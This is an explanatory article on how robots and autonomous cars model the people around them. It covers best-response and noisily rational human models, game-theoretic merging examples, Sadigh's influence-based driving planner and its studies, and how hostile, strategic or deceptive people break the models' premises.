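# When robots assume people are cooperative or rational: best-response human models and adversarial people

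## How a robot plans around a person

A robot that shares space with people has to choose its movements while they choose theirs. Examples are a self-driving car joining a motorway and a robot arm handing someone a mug. The robot's best action depends on what the person will do, and the person is usually watching the robot and adjusting. The robot's planning software therefore needs a *human model*, a rule for predicting what a person will do given the situation and the robot's own actions.

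Many models of people in robotics describe them as either helpful or sensibly self-interested. That description is often good enough, but it can fail badly with someone who refuses to give way, bluffs, or wants the robot to fail. Explaining why requires a little game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses.

### Two players, two reward functions

Roboticists often write the encounter down as a game between the robot and the person. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives a general version. The game has a state *x*, which covers the world, the robot and the person at a given moment: positions and speeds, but also things nobody can see, such as where the person is heading. At each time step the robot takes an action *u*_R and the person takes an action *u*_H, and the two actions together produce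 the next state. Each player also has a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is for that player:

robot: *r*_R(*x*, *u*_R, *u*_H; θ_R)  person: *r*_H(*x*, *u*_R, *u*_H; θ_H)

Each player tries to maximize its total reward over the encounter. Each player's reward depends on both players' actions, so neither can work out its best plan without some prediction of what the other will do. The symbol θ stands for whatever shapes a player's preferences, such as how much a driver minds losing two seconds compared with passing close to another car. The robot cannot observe the person's θ directly, and the person may have little idea what the engineers built the robot to value.

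Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, set up nearly the same game for shared jobs such as carrying a table. In their version, the robot's best policy has the highest expected total reward, averaged over the ways the person might behave. The accuracy of that average depends on the accuracy of the human model.

A motorway merge is small enough to work through by hand. Traffic researchers have treated it as a game before: *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* describes earlier work by Kita, in which one driver merges or stays in lane and the driver behind gives way or does not. Put a robot car in the joining lane and a human driver on the motorway, and suppose these payoffs:

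| | Driver yields | Driver continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Robot merges** | robot 3, driver 1 | robot −10, driver −10 |
| **Robot waits** | robot 0, driver 0 | robot 1, driver 3 |

Either player gets 3 for going first and 1 for going second. If both wait, neither gets anything, and if both go, they crash. These numbers are invented, and we assume for now that both players know all of them.

### Best response, equilibrium and moving first

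A *best response* is the action that gives a player the most reward when the other player's action is fixed. If the robot merges, the driver gets 1 by yielding and −10 by continuing, so the driver's best response is to yield. If the robot waits, the driver gets 0 by yielding and 3 by continuing, so the best response is to continue.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The merging game has three equilibria. In the first, the robot merges and the driver yields. In the second, the robot waits and the driver continues. In the third, both players randomise, with the robot merging 3 times in 14 and the driver yielding 11 times in 14. The cars then crash in about one encounter out of 22, and each player's average payoff is roughly 0.2, which is worse than going second. The definition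 gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over another.

The order of moves can determine who yields. In a *Stackelberg game*, one player, the *leader*, commits to an action, and the other, the *follower*, sees it and responds. Suppose the robot leads and the driver best-responds. If the robot merges, the driver yields and the robot gets a reward of 3. If the robot waits, the driver continues and the robot gets 1. So the robot merges. If the driver leads instead, the driver gets 3 and the robot gets 1, by the same reasoning.

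Fixing an order of moves also makes the mathematics easier. Without one, the car's best action depends on the driver's, which depends on the car's, and so on without end. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) avoids this regress by having the autonomous car act first while the human driver observes and then responds.

In a *zero-sum game*, such as chess, the two players' rewards add up to zero in every outcome, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Equilibrium play in such a game also secures a player's guaranteed value, the most reward it can be sure of whatever the opponent does. The merging game is not zero-sum, because a crash is bad for both players and both prefer either orderly outcome to a stand-off. Most encounters between robots and people also mix shared and opposed interests.

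### Why robots rarely solve the whole game

A four-cell game takes a minute to solve, but a real merge is a much larger game. It lasts several seconds, steering and braking are continuous, and both parties can react to each other throughout. Dragan gives three reasons not to model the person as solving this larger game: the computation is intractable, the game will usually have many equilibria, and people do not make everyday decisions that way.

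Planning is hard to compute because there are so many possible states. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) uses eight numbers to describe two cars on a highway. If each number is divided into ten possible values, there are 100 million states, and the standard algorithm goes through every pair of actions in each state at every time step. A third car described in the same way multiplies the number of states by 10,000. Fisac and colleagues avoided this computation by solving a much coarser game in advance, covering five seconds in half-second steps, and using its values to guide a detailed planner that planned only half a second ahead.

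Faster methods have appeared since. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) used a solver that replaces the game with a series of simpler ones that have exact solutions. It is quick, but it finds only approximate local equilibria, roughly, plans that no player could improve by a small change. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) found plans that no player could improve by switching to any other path in the search graph, and did so in seconds on ordinary hardware. That is still too slow for a car that must keep replanning, so the method computes a plan once and then executes it. In November 2026, *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* still described Nash equilibria of games with no fixed end as "notoriously hard to compute" outside the zero-sum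 case.

More computing power would not help a robot choose among equilibria. Peters and colleagues give the example of people walking towards each other, who can pass on the left or the right. Either side is fine if both choose it, but the result may be very bad if they aim at different equilibria. Engle and colleagues found equilibria in a single-lane merge that ranged from squeezing aggressively into the gap to waiting too cautiously. Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, met the same problem with a robot and a person picking up objects close together, and suggested that social norms and personality decide which equilibrium people follow. Their robot inferred the equilibrium from the person's movements. With a simulated partner, it had less than half as many collisions as the best alternative they tried.

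Human drivers face this choice as well. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) put nine pairs of people in control of two cars approaching a merge point. Neither car had right of way, and the drivers could communicate only through the cars' motion. When one car had a head start in position or speed, the outcome was often predictable. In five of the ten unequal set-ups, the same car went first every time, excluding the few trials that ended in a collision. When the cars were level, each went first about half the time, and the drivers typically took longest to settle the order. The results fit the theory well enough, though nine pairs in a simplified simulator without steering is limited evidence. A clear advantage for one car determines which equilibrium the drivers reach, and without one the equilibrium depends on something less visible.

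The same drivers held a steady acceleration and changed it at a few decision points. People solving a game by continuous optimisation would have kept adjusting it. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (2024), a later paper by the same team, reproduced much of this behaviour with simulated drivers who change their plan when the risk of a collision crosses a personal threshold or stays low for a while.

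*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger but more artificial test, with 93,460 choices in 2,416 games. Each game had two players and two actions, like the merging game. The paper scores theories on a scale from 0%, no better than random guessing, to 100%, as good as a neural network trained on the same choices. Nash equilibrium scored 22%. A model in which people work out a best response just once, with some random error and a dislike of risk, scored 82%. The participants got no feedback and met a new partner each time, so the figures describe first encounters, not practised habits like driving. Even so, best response with some noise seems to describe people much better than equilibrium does.

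### Noisy rationality

The usual way to add that noise is *noisy rationality*, also called the Boltzmann model. The person can choose any action, but picks better ones more often:

P(action) = exp(β × reward of that action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all available actions

The parameter β, the *inverse temperature*, sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and at large values the person almost always picks the best one. Zhu and colleagues use the same formula for two actions, with η in place of β. Some versions, including those of Dragan and Fisac and colleagues, leave β out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten.

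In the merging game a driver who faces a merge compares 1 with −10, so the probability of yielding is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−11β)). The robot can use this to work out what each of its own actions is worth on average:

| β | Chance that the driver yields to a merge | Robot's average reward from merging | Robot's average reward from waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 75% | −0.2 | 0.6 |
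| 0.2 | 90% | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 1 | over 99.99% | 3.0 | 1.0 |

With these payoffs, merging is the robot's better choice once β is above about 0.135. The model also assumes that the more a mistake lowers a person's payoff, the less often they make it. At β = 1, the probability that a driver continues into a merging car is 1 in 60,000. If a driver does this on purpose, the model can only treat it as a very unlikely mistake.

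Because the formula gives the probability of each action for a given reward function, a robot can also use it in reverse, to estimate from a person's actions which reward function that person probably has.

### Four simple models of a person

Since solving the full game is out of reach, robots use simpler human models, with or without the noise.

A robot can treat the person as a **moving obstacle**. It predicts a path for them, often by assuming constant speed and heading, and plans to stay clear of it. Nothing the robot does changes the prediction. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, call the resulting behavior physically safe but defensive and opaque. At the extreme, the robot hardly moves, which roboticists call the "frozen robot" problem. In the merging game, the robot predicts that the driver will continue, so it waits and earns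 1, even if the driver would have let it in.

The robot can assume that the person is a **perfect collaborator**, who has the same reward function as the robot and will do their part of the best joint plan. The robot then plans for both of them. People depart from the plan almost at once, but the robot can recompute it after every step. Dragan reports a study in which 234 people worked with a robot avatar on route-planning puzzles. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot replanned than when it kept to its original plan. The assumption works less well when good coordination depends on conventions the person does not share. In an environment based on the cooking game *Overcooked*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that AI agents that assume their partner is optimal or similar to themselves can settle into routines that people cannot follow.

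A **short-sighted collaborator** still shares the robot's reward but picks whatever looks best at the moment. In Dragan's handover example, people tend to take a mug in the most comfortable way, even if they then have to twist an arm or change grip to put it on a shelf. A robot that expects this can hold the mug so that the comfortable grip also works for the shelf. The person's choice now depends on the robot's, and the robot can take this into account when it plans.

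**The best responder.** The person has their own reward function, which may conflict with the robot's, and treats the robot's plan as fixed. The robot's problem then has one optimisation inside another. For each plan **u**_R it might follow, it works out the person's reply, and then it picks the plan whose reply suits it best:

person's reply: **u**_H\*(**u**_R) = the **u**_H that maximises *R*_H(*x*⁰, **u**_R, **u**_H)

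robot's plan: **u**_R\* = the **u**_R that maximises *R*_R(*x*⁰, **u**_R, **u**_H\*(**u**_R))

The bold letters stand for sequences of actions, *x*⁰ for the starting state and *R* for total reward. This is the leader-and-follower game described above, with the robot as leader. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) uses this model in its driving experiments.

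The extra foresight takes computing time. Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, compared three models of the other driver in a driving simulator. Planning with the best-response model took about four times as long as planning with a model that assumes the other car keeps a constant velocity. An intermediate model, in which the driver pursues a goal but expects the robot to hold its speed, took about twice as long. When the robot had to merge into a gap too small for it, only the best-response model predicted that the other driver would make room once the robot began to edge in. The other driver was also simulated, so the comparison shows what each model allows a robot to plan but provides little evidence about how often real drivers make room.

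In the merging game, a perfect collaborator would also yield, but only because yielding gives the robot its payoff of 3, whereas the best responder yields to avoid a crash. The robot can therefore rely on a driver to yield even if that driver has no wish to help it, as long as the driver treats the merge as settled and has the payoffs shown in the table.

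## The best-response model and why it works in everyday interaction

In 2016 Sadigh and colleagues turned the best-response model into a working planner for a simulated car. The planner first learns a reward function from recordings of human driving. During an encounter it predicts how the other driver would respond to a candidate plan, adjusts the plan until the predicted response suits the car's goals, carries out the first step, and plans again. Sadigh's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), sets out the mathematics and experiments in detail.

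### Learning what a driver wants

The driver's reward at each moment is a weighted sum of *features*, numbers that describe things a driver probably cares about:

*r*_H = *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + … + *w*₅φ₅

Sadigh chose the five features φ by hand: distance to the edge of the road, distance to the middle of the lane, speed compared with the limit, whether the car points along the road, and closeness to the other car. The closeness feature extends further along the other car's direction of travel than to its sides, so a gap of a few metres behind that car counts as tighter than the same gap beside it.

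*Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates the weights *w* from recorded driving. It looks for the weights that make the recordings most probable under the noisy-rationality formula, applied to whole stretches of driving instead of single actions. If the driver brakes early whenever another car comes near, for example, a heavy penalty for closeness will fit the recordings better than a light one.

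All the recordings came from one person, who drove in a simulator among autonomous cars that followed preset routes. The planner accounts for noise in human choices only while learning, and when it plans, it predicts only the response with the highest reward. Sadigh suggests a probabilistic version as a next step.

### Planning through the driver's reply

In Sadigh's derivation, the driver watches what the robot has done so far, guesses what it will do next, and picks the best reply to that guess. Sadigh then assumes the guess is right, because the robot plans only a short way ahead and a driver can extrapolate that far. The driver's reply therefore depends only on the starting state and the robot's true plan, which gives the nested problem from the previous section. Engineers call such a system *underactuated* because the robot controls its own car directly but the other car only through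 the driver's reactions.

A plan is a sequence of steering and acceleration values, so there are far too many plans to try them all. The planner instead starts with one candidate and keeps improving it by following the gradient, the direction of change that raises the robot's reward fastest. A change of plan affects that reward directly, and also through what the driver does about it:

d*R*_R/d**u**_R = ∂*R*_R/∂**u**_R + (∂*R*_R/∂**u**_H) × (∂**u**_H\*/∂**u**_R)

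The last factor, the change in the driver's reply when the robot changes its plan, is the awkward one. The reply is itself the result of an optimisation, and there is no formula for it to differentiate. Sadigh gets round this with *implicit differentiation*. At the driver's best reply no small change brings any gain, so ∂*R*_H/∂**u**_H = 0. This has to stay true when the robot's plan shifts slightly, so both sides can be differentiated with respect to **u**_R. Rearranging gives

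∂**u**_H\*/∂**u**_R = −[∂²*R*_H/∂**u**_H²]⁻¹ × ∂²*R*_H/∂**u**_H∂**u**_R

The right-hand factor measures how much the robot's move changes the driver's incentive to act differently. The factor in brackets measures how sharply the driver's reward drops on either side of the best reply. A driver who hardly cares whether they brake slightly more or less is easy to influence.

An invented example with one number per player shows what this derivative adds. The robot chooses how far to edge into the driver's lane, *e*, and the driver chooses how hard to brake, *b*. Crowding is *e* − *b*, and both dislike it. The driver also dislikes braking, and the robot likes moving over:

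driver's reward = −*b*² − (*e* − *b*)²  robot's reward = *e* − (*e* − *b*)²

The driver's best reply is to brake by half of *e*, and the formula above duly gives a derivative of ½. The robot can treat the braking in three ways:

| The robot's treatment of the driver's braking | Robot edges in by | Driver brakes by | Robot's reward | Robot's reward if the driver never brakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
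| Assumes there will be none, and plans once | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Takes the latest amount as fixed, and replans until nothing changes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Predicts it as a reply to the robot's own plan | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The middle row is the Nash equilibrium of this game, which a robot can reach just by reacting to what it observes. With the derivative, the robot also accounts for the braking that its own movement will cause. This raises the robot's reward but lowers the driver's from −0.5 to −2. The last column shows what the robot would lose if the driver did not brake at all.

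For the real problem, Sadigh used L-BFGS, a standard gradient method, which ran in close to real time. It finds a local optimum, meaning a plan that no small change would improve, but a very different plan might be better. Dragan lists poor local optima among the unsolved difficulties. The robot then carries out only the first step of its plan, observes the new positions of both cars and solves the problem again, a method called *model predictive control*.

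### Can the robot influence real drivers?

Sadigh tested the planner on ten people, all with a driving licence and at least two years' experience. They used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a car seen from above on a screen. In each of three scenarios, a control robot earned reward for going fast and avoiding collisions, while an experimental robot earned extra reward for having a particular effect on the person.

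| Effect that earned extra reward | What the robot did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person slows down | Merged in front of them | Lower squared speed than with the control robot (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001) |
| The person moves left, or moves right | Blocked two lanes, leaving a third free | Drivers moved further to the intended side (F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001) |
| The person crosses an intersection first | Backed up slightly | More drivers went first (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001) |

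The p-values mean that differences this large would be very rare if the robot's reward had no effect on the drivers. The drivers moved in the intended direction, though their paths did not match the planner's predictions exactly.

The planner had the car back up because this made it safer for the other driver to go, which made going the driver's best response. Nobody had programmed the car to reverse as a signal. To a person at an intersection this looks like courtesy, but it came from the same calculation that had the robot cut in front of someone to slow them down.

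Dragan describes this study as a comparison with a robot that treats people as obstacles, but in Sadigh's account the two robots were rewarded for different things. The study is therefore good evidence that a robot can use the model to push drivers in a chosen direction, and weaker evidence that the model works better than other human models in ordinary driving. On the second point, Sadigh and colleagues report in the 2018 journal version that a robot planning this way was more efficient than one that treated the person as a moving obstacle.

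Sadigh acknowledges that the simulator was simple and that a car on a real road would need more emphasis on safety and a longer planning horizon. Sadigh also notes that not all drivers act the same and that the planner handles only one at a time. It is not even clear, Sadigh writes, how to formulate the problem when several drivers all react to one another.

People may also behave differently when a crash can't hurt them. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, point out that a driver looking down on a simulated road has no sense of risk, feels no motion and does not see the other car loom. Such a driver might give way more or less readily than one on a motorway.

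### Shared tasks

In driving, the person's and the robot's reward functions partly conflict. When the two work on the same task, their rewards largely agree, so the robot can use a cruder model of the person, as in the route-planning study mentioned earlier.

Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, ran it as an online game. A person and a robot avatar had to visit five or six targets as quickly as possible. Either player could complete some of the targets alone, while others needed both players there at once, and the two could not communicate. The researchers analysed the results of 196 of the 234 participants, after excluding 32 who failed attention checks and 6 because of an experimental error. Each person played 45 rounds, divided among three robots:

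- The **fixed** robot worked out the best joint plan at the start and kept to its own part, replanning only if the plan became impossible.
- The **reactive** robot worked out a new joint plan each time the person reached a target.
- The **predictive** robot replanned while the person was still moving, as soon as it had an idea of which target they were heading for.

All three robots assumed that the person would play perfectly from then on. For half the participants, the predictive robot knew the person's next target for certain. For the other half, it had to infer the target from their movement using a noisily rational model, in which a step towards a target made that target more likely. The researchers gave the person's avatar a curved path so that this inference would sometimes go wrong. The robot inferred the wrong target about 27% of the time, and 41% on the hardest layout.

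The reactive robot's teams finished 0.52 seconds faster per round than the fixed robot's. Perfect prediction saved a further 0.69 seconds, and error-prone prediction saved a further 0.47. The person and the robot went for the same single-player target 18.1% of the time with the fixed robot, 8.6% with error-prone prediction, and 1.5% with perfect prediction. On seven-point scales for qualities such as trust and fluency, people rated the reactive robot 0.72 points above the fixed one, and the error-prone predictive robot another 0.91 points above that.

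So a robot that had the wrong model of its partner, and mispredicted the partner's next move more than a quarter of the time, still did clearly better than one that did not adapt. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick replanning limits the effect of these errors, because each new plan starts from where the person has actually gone and gives them a fresh chance to act optimally.

The task was an easy test, however. The researchers paid a small bonus for fast rounds, so the person and the robot had the same goal by design. Participants chose targets but did not steer. Liu and colleagues add that people do not always want a robot to adapt to them. In factories where work is scheduled in advance, people prefer the robot to take the lead and give instructions.

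In the handover study that Dragan summarises, a robot hands a mug to a short-sighted collaborator. This setup is closer to the driving planner, except that the robot and the person have the same reward, which is the person's physical comfort. In tests with people, the robot's choice of hold improved how they took the object.

The mathematics is almost the same as in the merging planner, where the robot also chooses its action to get a particular response from the person. The person taking the mug ends up more comfortable, but the driver who brakes for the robot may be worse off than if the robot had stayed in its lane. The best-response model covers both cases because it assumes only that people do what is best for themselves in the situation the robot has created.

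### Five premises

The case for using the model in everyday life rests on five premises:

1. The person takes the robot's plan as fixed.
2. The robot knows the person's reward function.
3. That reward function makes giving way better for the person than conflict.
4. The person can see or predict the robot's plan.
5. The robot's errors are small enough for replanning to correct.

If all five premises hold, the person's actual response will be close to the predicted one, and a plan based on that prediction will work about as well as predicted. The third premise matters only when the robot and the person want different things. In a handover, they may want the same thing, so neither has to give way.

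**The person takes the robot's plan as fixed.** This is a reasonable assumption in a merge, which lasts a few seconds and involves two drivers who will probably never meet again. A driver has little time to bargain and little to gain from a reputation for stubbornness. Once the other car is halfway across the line, its plan is more or less fixed, and the driver can only usefully decide how to respond. The laboratory games in the previous section also support the assumption for first encounters, because a model in which people work out one best response, with some noise, described them far better than equilibrium did. In shared tasks, people have even less reason to resist, since changing the robot's plan would usually hurt them too.

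Still, the model's assumption about what people try to do can be false. In the invented example above, the driver ends up with −2 when the robot edges in by 2, and would have had about −0.1 if the robot had edged in by only 0.5. A driver who could make the robot back off by refusing to brake would have good reason to refuse, and if the robot still expected them to brake, the two could collide. Sadigh writes that the human model "would certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios", but defends it as useful enough for day-to-day tasks.

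The best-response model assumes that the robot knows the person's reward, and in broad terms it often does. Nearly all drivers want to stay on the road, make progress and avoid hitting anything, and nearly everyone taking a mug wants to avoid twisting their arm. A robot can therefore infer much of a person's reward from preferences that most people share.

Predicting the details of human driving is much harder. Siebinga and colleagues rebuilt the driver model from Sadigh and colleagues' published equations and code, with a slightly simplified collision term, and compared its predictions with recordings of highway traffic. The model chose the right kind of manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or following the car ahead, in only 40% of its predictions. It also did not carry out manoeuvres the way human drivers do. The researchers had learned the weights from the recorded drivers themselves, so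 using one person's preferences for everybody cannot by itself explain the model's failure.

This is a poor result for the premise that the robot *knows* the reward, but it is a smaller problem for the merging planner than it might seem. Predicting that a driver will brake when a car moves in front of them requires knowing little more than that the driver strongly dislikes crashing, while predicting a lane change on an open road requires knowing precisely how the driver weighs different preferences. Siebinga and colleagues did not measure how the errors would affect a robot's driving, and they accept that a robot with an inaccurate model could still be safe if its designers know how large the errors can get.

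A robot can also learn about the particular person in front of it. In the extended planner, which the 2018 journal version also covers, the robot holds a *belief*, a probability for each of several possible reward functions θ, and updates it after each action by the person:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(the person's action, given θ and the robot's action)

Suppose the robot thinks a driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. It nudges towards their lane. If an attentive driver would brake 90% of the time and a distracted one 20% of the time, then braking raises the probability of "attentive" to 82%, and carrying on lowers it to 11%. Had the robot stayed in the middle of its own lane, both kinds of driver would probably have carried on, and it would have learned almost nothing. So the planner adds a bonus to the robot's reward for actions that should reduce its uncertainty:

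robot's reward = usual reward + λ × (uncertainty before − uncertainty after)

λ sets how much the robot values information, and the uncertainty is the *entropy* of the belief, which is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. With this bonus, the simulated car inched forward at intersections and nudged into lanes to see what the other driver would do. Sadigh and colleagues found that such probing significantly outperformed passive watching. The robot can also use what it learns to decide to hold back. In an example from *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020), the car does not merge if it senses that the other driver is distracted.

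In *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, Bestick, Pandya and colleagues had a robot offer people objects in different positions and learn what each person finds comfortable from how they respond.

Learning online helps only if the robot's list of possibilities includes something close to the truth. Sadigh created the distracted driver by lowering the weight on avoiding collisions in the learned reward function, so the robot was choosing between two types of driver that its designer had thought of. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared robots that model a driver as an agent with robots that learn the driver's behavior directly, and took for granted that a robot's assumptions about people will be wrong in practice.

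**Giving way is better than conflict.** This is the premise the model relies on most in traffic, and it is usually the safest of the five. A driver who slows down loses a second or two, while a collision could destroy the car or kill the driver. The merging game valued these outcomes at 1 and −10, and the real difference is surely larger. The robot can therefore do without a precise reward function, because the driver's exact taste for speed hardly matters when the alternative is a crash.

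However, the comparison depends on the options the robot leaves the driver. The driver can give way by easing off the accelerator if the robot merges with plenty of room, but if there is very little room, giving way means braking hard with another car close behind, and it may no longer be the better choice. The robot's plan therefore partly determines whether the premise is true.

**The person can see or predict the plan.** Sadigh's planner computes the driver's response as if the driver had read the robot's plan. Real drivers haven't, but they can roughly predict it a second or two ahead, because cars are heavy and change direction slowly, and a car drifting towards the lane line will usually cross it. In a handover, the person can see how the robot is holding the mug before they reach for it.

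A robot can also make its intentions easier to infer. Dragan describes planners that choose a plan whose first few actions make the rest easy to guess, even if another plan would be somewhat more efficient. In her group's user studies, people seemed to find it easier to coordinate with robots that planned this way. Another planner had a robot arm exaggerate its movement towards one of two bottles, and people worked out sooner which one it was reaching for.

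**Errors are small enough to correct.** No human model is exactly right, so a model's usefulness depends on how quickly the robot detects an error and how well it can still correct it. Correction was very easy in the route-planning game because the robot could recompute the joint plan as the person moved, and a wrong guess caused only a split-second delay. Errors in a handover are almost as easy to correct, since a person who dislikes the angle of the mug can change their grip.

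In traffic, too, a robot can often correct a wrong prediction by replanning. If it starts to drift across and sees the other driver speed up, it can drift back, which is easy at the start of a merge but gets harder later. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 15 metres in half a second. If the robot has already moved across by the time it detects that the driver is not going to brake, there may be no safe plan left, however often it replans.

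## What makes a person adversarial: aims, strategy and deception

A driver who fails to brake for a merging robot may be looking at a phone, running late, betting that the robot will back off, or hoping for a crash. The robot sees much the same thing in each case, but it needs some way to tell these drivers apart because they may respond differently to what it does. A horn might get the attention of the driver looking at a phone, but it would not deter the one who wants a crash. It helps to ask what the person wants, whether they choose their actions based on how they expect the robot to react, and whether they are trying to make it believe something false.

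### Aims

A person may share the robot's goal, pursue a goal of their own, or want the robot to fail. In the merging game, an ordinary driver who goes first leaves the robot with 1 instead of 3, but gains nothing from the robot's loss as such. A *hostile* person does gain from it. Their reward rises when the robot's falls, even if nothing else changes for them:

person's reward = own payoff − *h* × robot's payoff

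Here *h* is zero for the ordinary driver and positive for a hostile one. If the robot merges, the driver gets 1 − 3*h* by yielding and −10 + 10*h* by continuing, so continuing is better only when *h* is above 11/13, or about 0.85. A driver with an *h* of 0.5 is hostile to the robot but still brakes, because the driver would be in the crash too. The best-response model can therefore still predict what a fairly hostile driver will do in traffic.

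This assumption holds much less often when the person has little to lose. Someone who kicks over a delivery robot on a pavement risks almost nothing, so a small *h* is enough. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that travelled thousands of miles with help from strangers before vandals, apparently adults, attacked it.

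### Strategy and deception

A best responder treats the robot's plan as fixed. A *strategic* person treats it as something they can change:

strategic person: the **u**_H that maximises *R*_H(**u**_R\*(**u**_H), **u**_H)

The term **u**_R\*(**u**_H) is the robot's reaction to what the person does. The person now leads and the robot follows, so a driver who can convincingly commit to continuing gets 3 from the leader-and-follower game instead of 1. A driver can do this without being hostile, as long as the robot reacts.

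Strategic behavior can also help the robot. When Carroll and colleagues paired people with AI cooks in *Overcooked*, some of the AI cooks kept trying to take the same route to the serving hatch even when a person was standing in it. People noticed this during the game and stayed out of the way. They chose their moves based on the AI's behavior, and the team did better as a result. A strategic person is adversarial only when the strategy works against the robot's task.

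A *deceptive* person acts so that the robot will believe something false. Deception is a kind of strategy, since a false belief helps the person only by changing what the robot does. A driver who openly refuses to brake is strategic but honest. The robot that nudges towards a driver's lane to test their attention can be deceived. If the driver carries on, the robot takes this as a sign of distraction and may hold back, so an attentive driver who knows this can carry on deliberately and keep the lane. The robot's calculation is correct, but it assumes that the driver's action reveals their attention, when the driver chose the action to mislead it.

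### Telling all this from error

A person who simply makes a mistake is doing none of these things. Under noisy rationality, people make a mistake less often the more they lose by it, regardless of what the robot loses. A hostile person finds an action more attractive the more the robot loses by it. A strategic person's behavior, unlike a careless person's, should change with the robot's habits. These differences would show up over many encounters, but a robot usually has only one, lasting a few seconds.

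A robot can also mistake an unusual aim for incompetence. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an *Overcooked* player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. The player had a clear plan, but their AI partner had no way to represent it and added onions, which produced mixed soups worth nothing.

### Five hard cases

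| Person | What they want | Do they act on the robot's reaction? | Do they mislead it? | Premises that fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distracted driver | To get where they are going | No | No | The person can see or predict the plan |
| Hurried pedestrian | To save time | Only if they count on it to stop | Rarely | The robot knows the person's reward; sometimes also that the person takes the plan as fixed |
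| Child blocking a robot for fun | To see it react or get stuck | Yes | Usually not | The person takes the plan as fixed; giving way is better than conflict |
| Protester | To stop it or draw attention | Yes | Usually not | The person takes the plan as fixed; giving way is better than conflict |
| Driver staging a crash | Insurance money | Yes | Yes | All except that the person can predict the plan |

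The distracted driver can cause the same collision as a hostile one but is not adversarial in any of the three senses. The pedestrian is harder to classify. Someone who rushes across the road without a thought for the car just cares more about time than the robot assumed, while someone who steps out because the car is sure to brake is acting strategically. The two look identical from the car, but only the first would have stepped out in front of a vehicle that could not stop.

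*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes children in a shopping mall who persistently obstructed a robot, insulted it, and at times kicked and punched it. Planning a better path around such a child doesn't help, because the child is trying to get in the way. The researchers built a statistical model of when abuse happens and combined it with a simulator of pedestrian movement, so that the robot could predict abuse and leave before it began. This reduced the abuse in a real mall. So a robot can respond usefully to an adversarial person without working out what they want, at least when it is free to go somewhere else.

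A protester who stands in front of a robotaxi wants the trip to fail but relies on the car not to hit them, and would probably not stand there if the car could not stop. The protester therefore opposes the robot's task but shares its goal of avoiding injury.

The staged crash doesn't fit the definition of hostility well. The driver may be indifferent to the robot and just as willing to hit any other car, in which case *h* is zero and the driver wants the collision because their own payoff from it is positive. This hardly matters for the robot's planner, because either way the person prefers the crash. The driver also has to pass for an ordinary motorist until it is too late for the robot to replan, and needs to predict the robot's plan fairly well to time the crash. The premise that people can read the robot's intentions holds here, but it helps the driver cause the collision.

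### What the robot can secure against a hostile driver

If *h* is so large that the driver's own payoff no longer matters, the driver wants only to minimize the robot's payoff, and the merging game becomes zero-sum. The best-response planner described earlier would merge because it predicts a payoff of 3, but it would get −10.

A robot that plans for such a driver can still secure its *guaranteed value*, also called the *maximin*:

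guaranteed value = the maximum, over the robot's strategies, of the minimum, over the driver's actions, of the robot's reward

If the robot merges, its payoff could be as low as −10. If it waits, it is guaranteed at least 0, which it gets when the driver yields as well. A hostile driver has reason to yield to a waiting robot because driving on would give the robot 1.

The robot can do slightly better by choosing at random. If it merges with probability *p*, its average reward is 3*p* against a driver who yields and 1 − 11*p* against one who continues. Raising *p* helps in one case and hurts in the other, so the worst case is best where the two are equal:

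3*p* = 1 − 11*p*, so *p* = 1/14, and the robot gets 3/14, or about 0.21, either way

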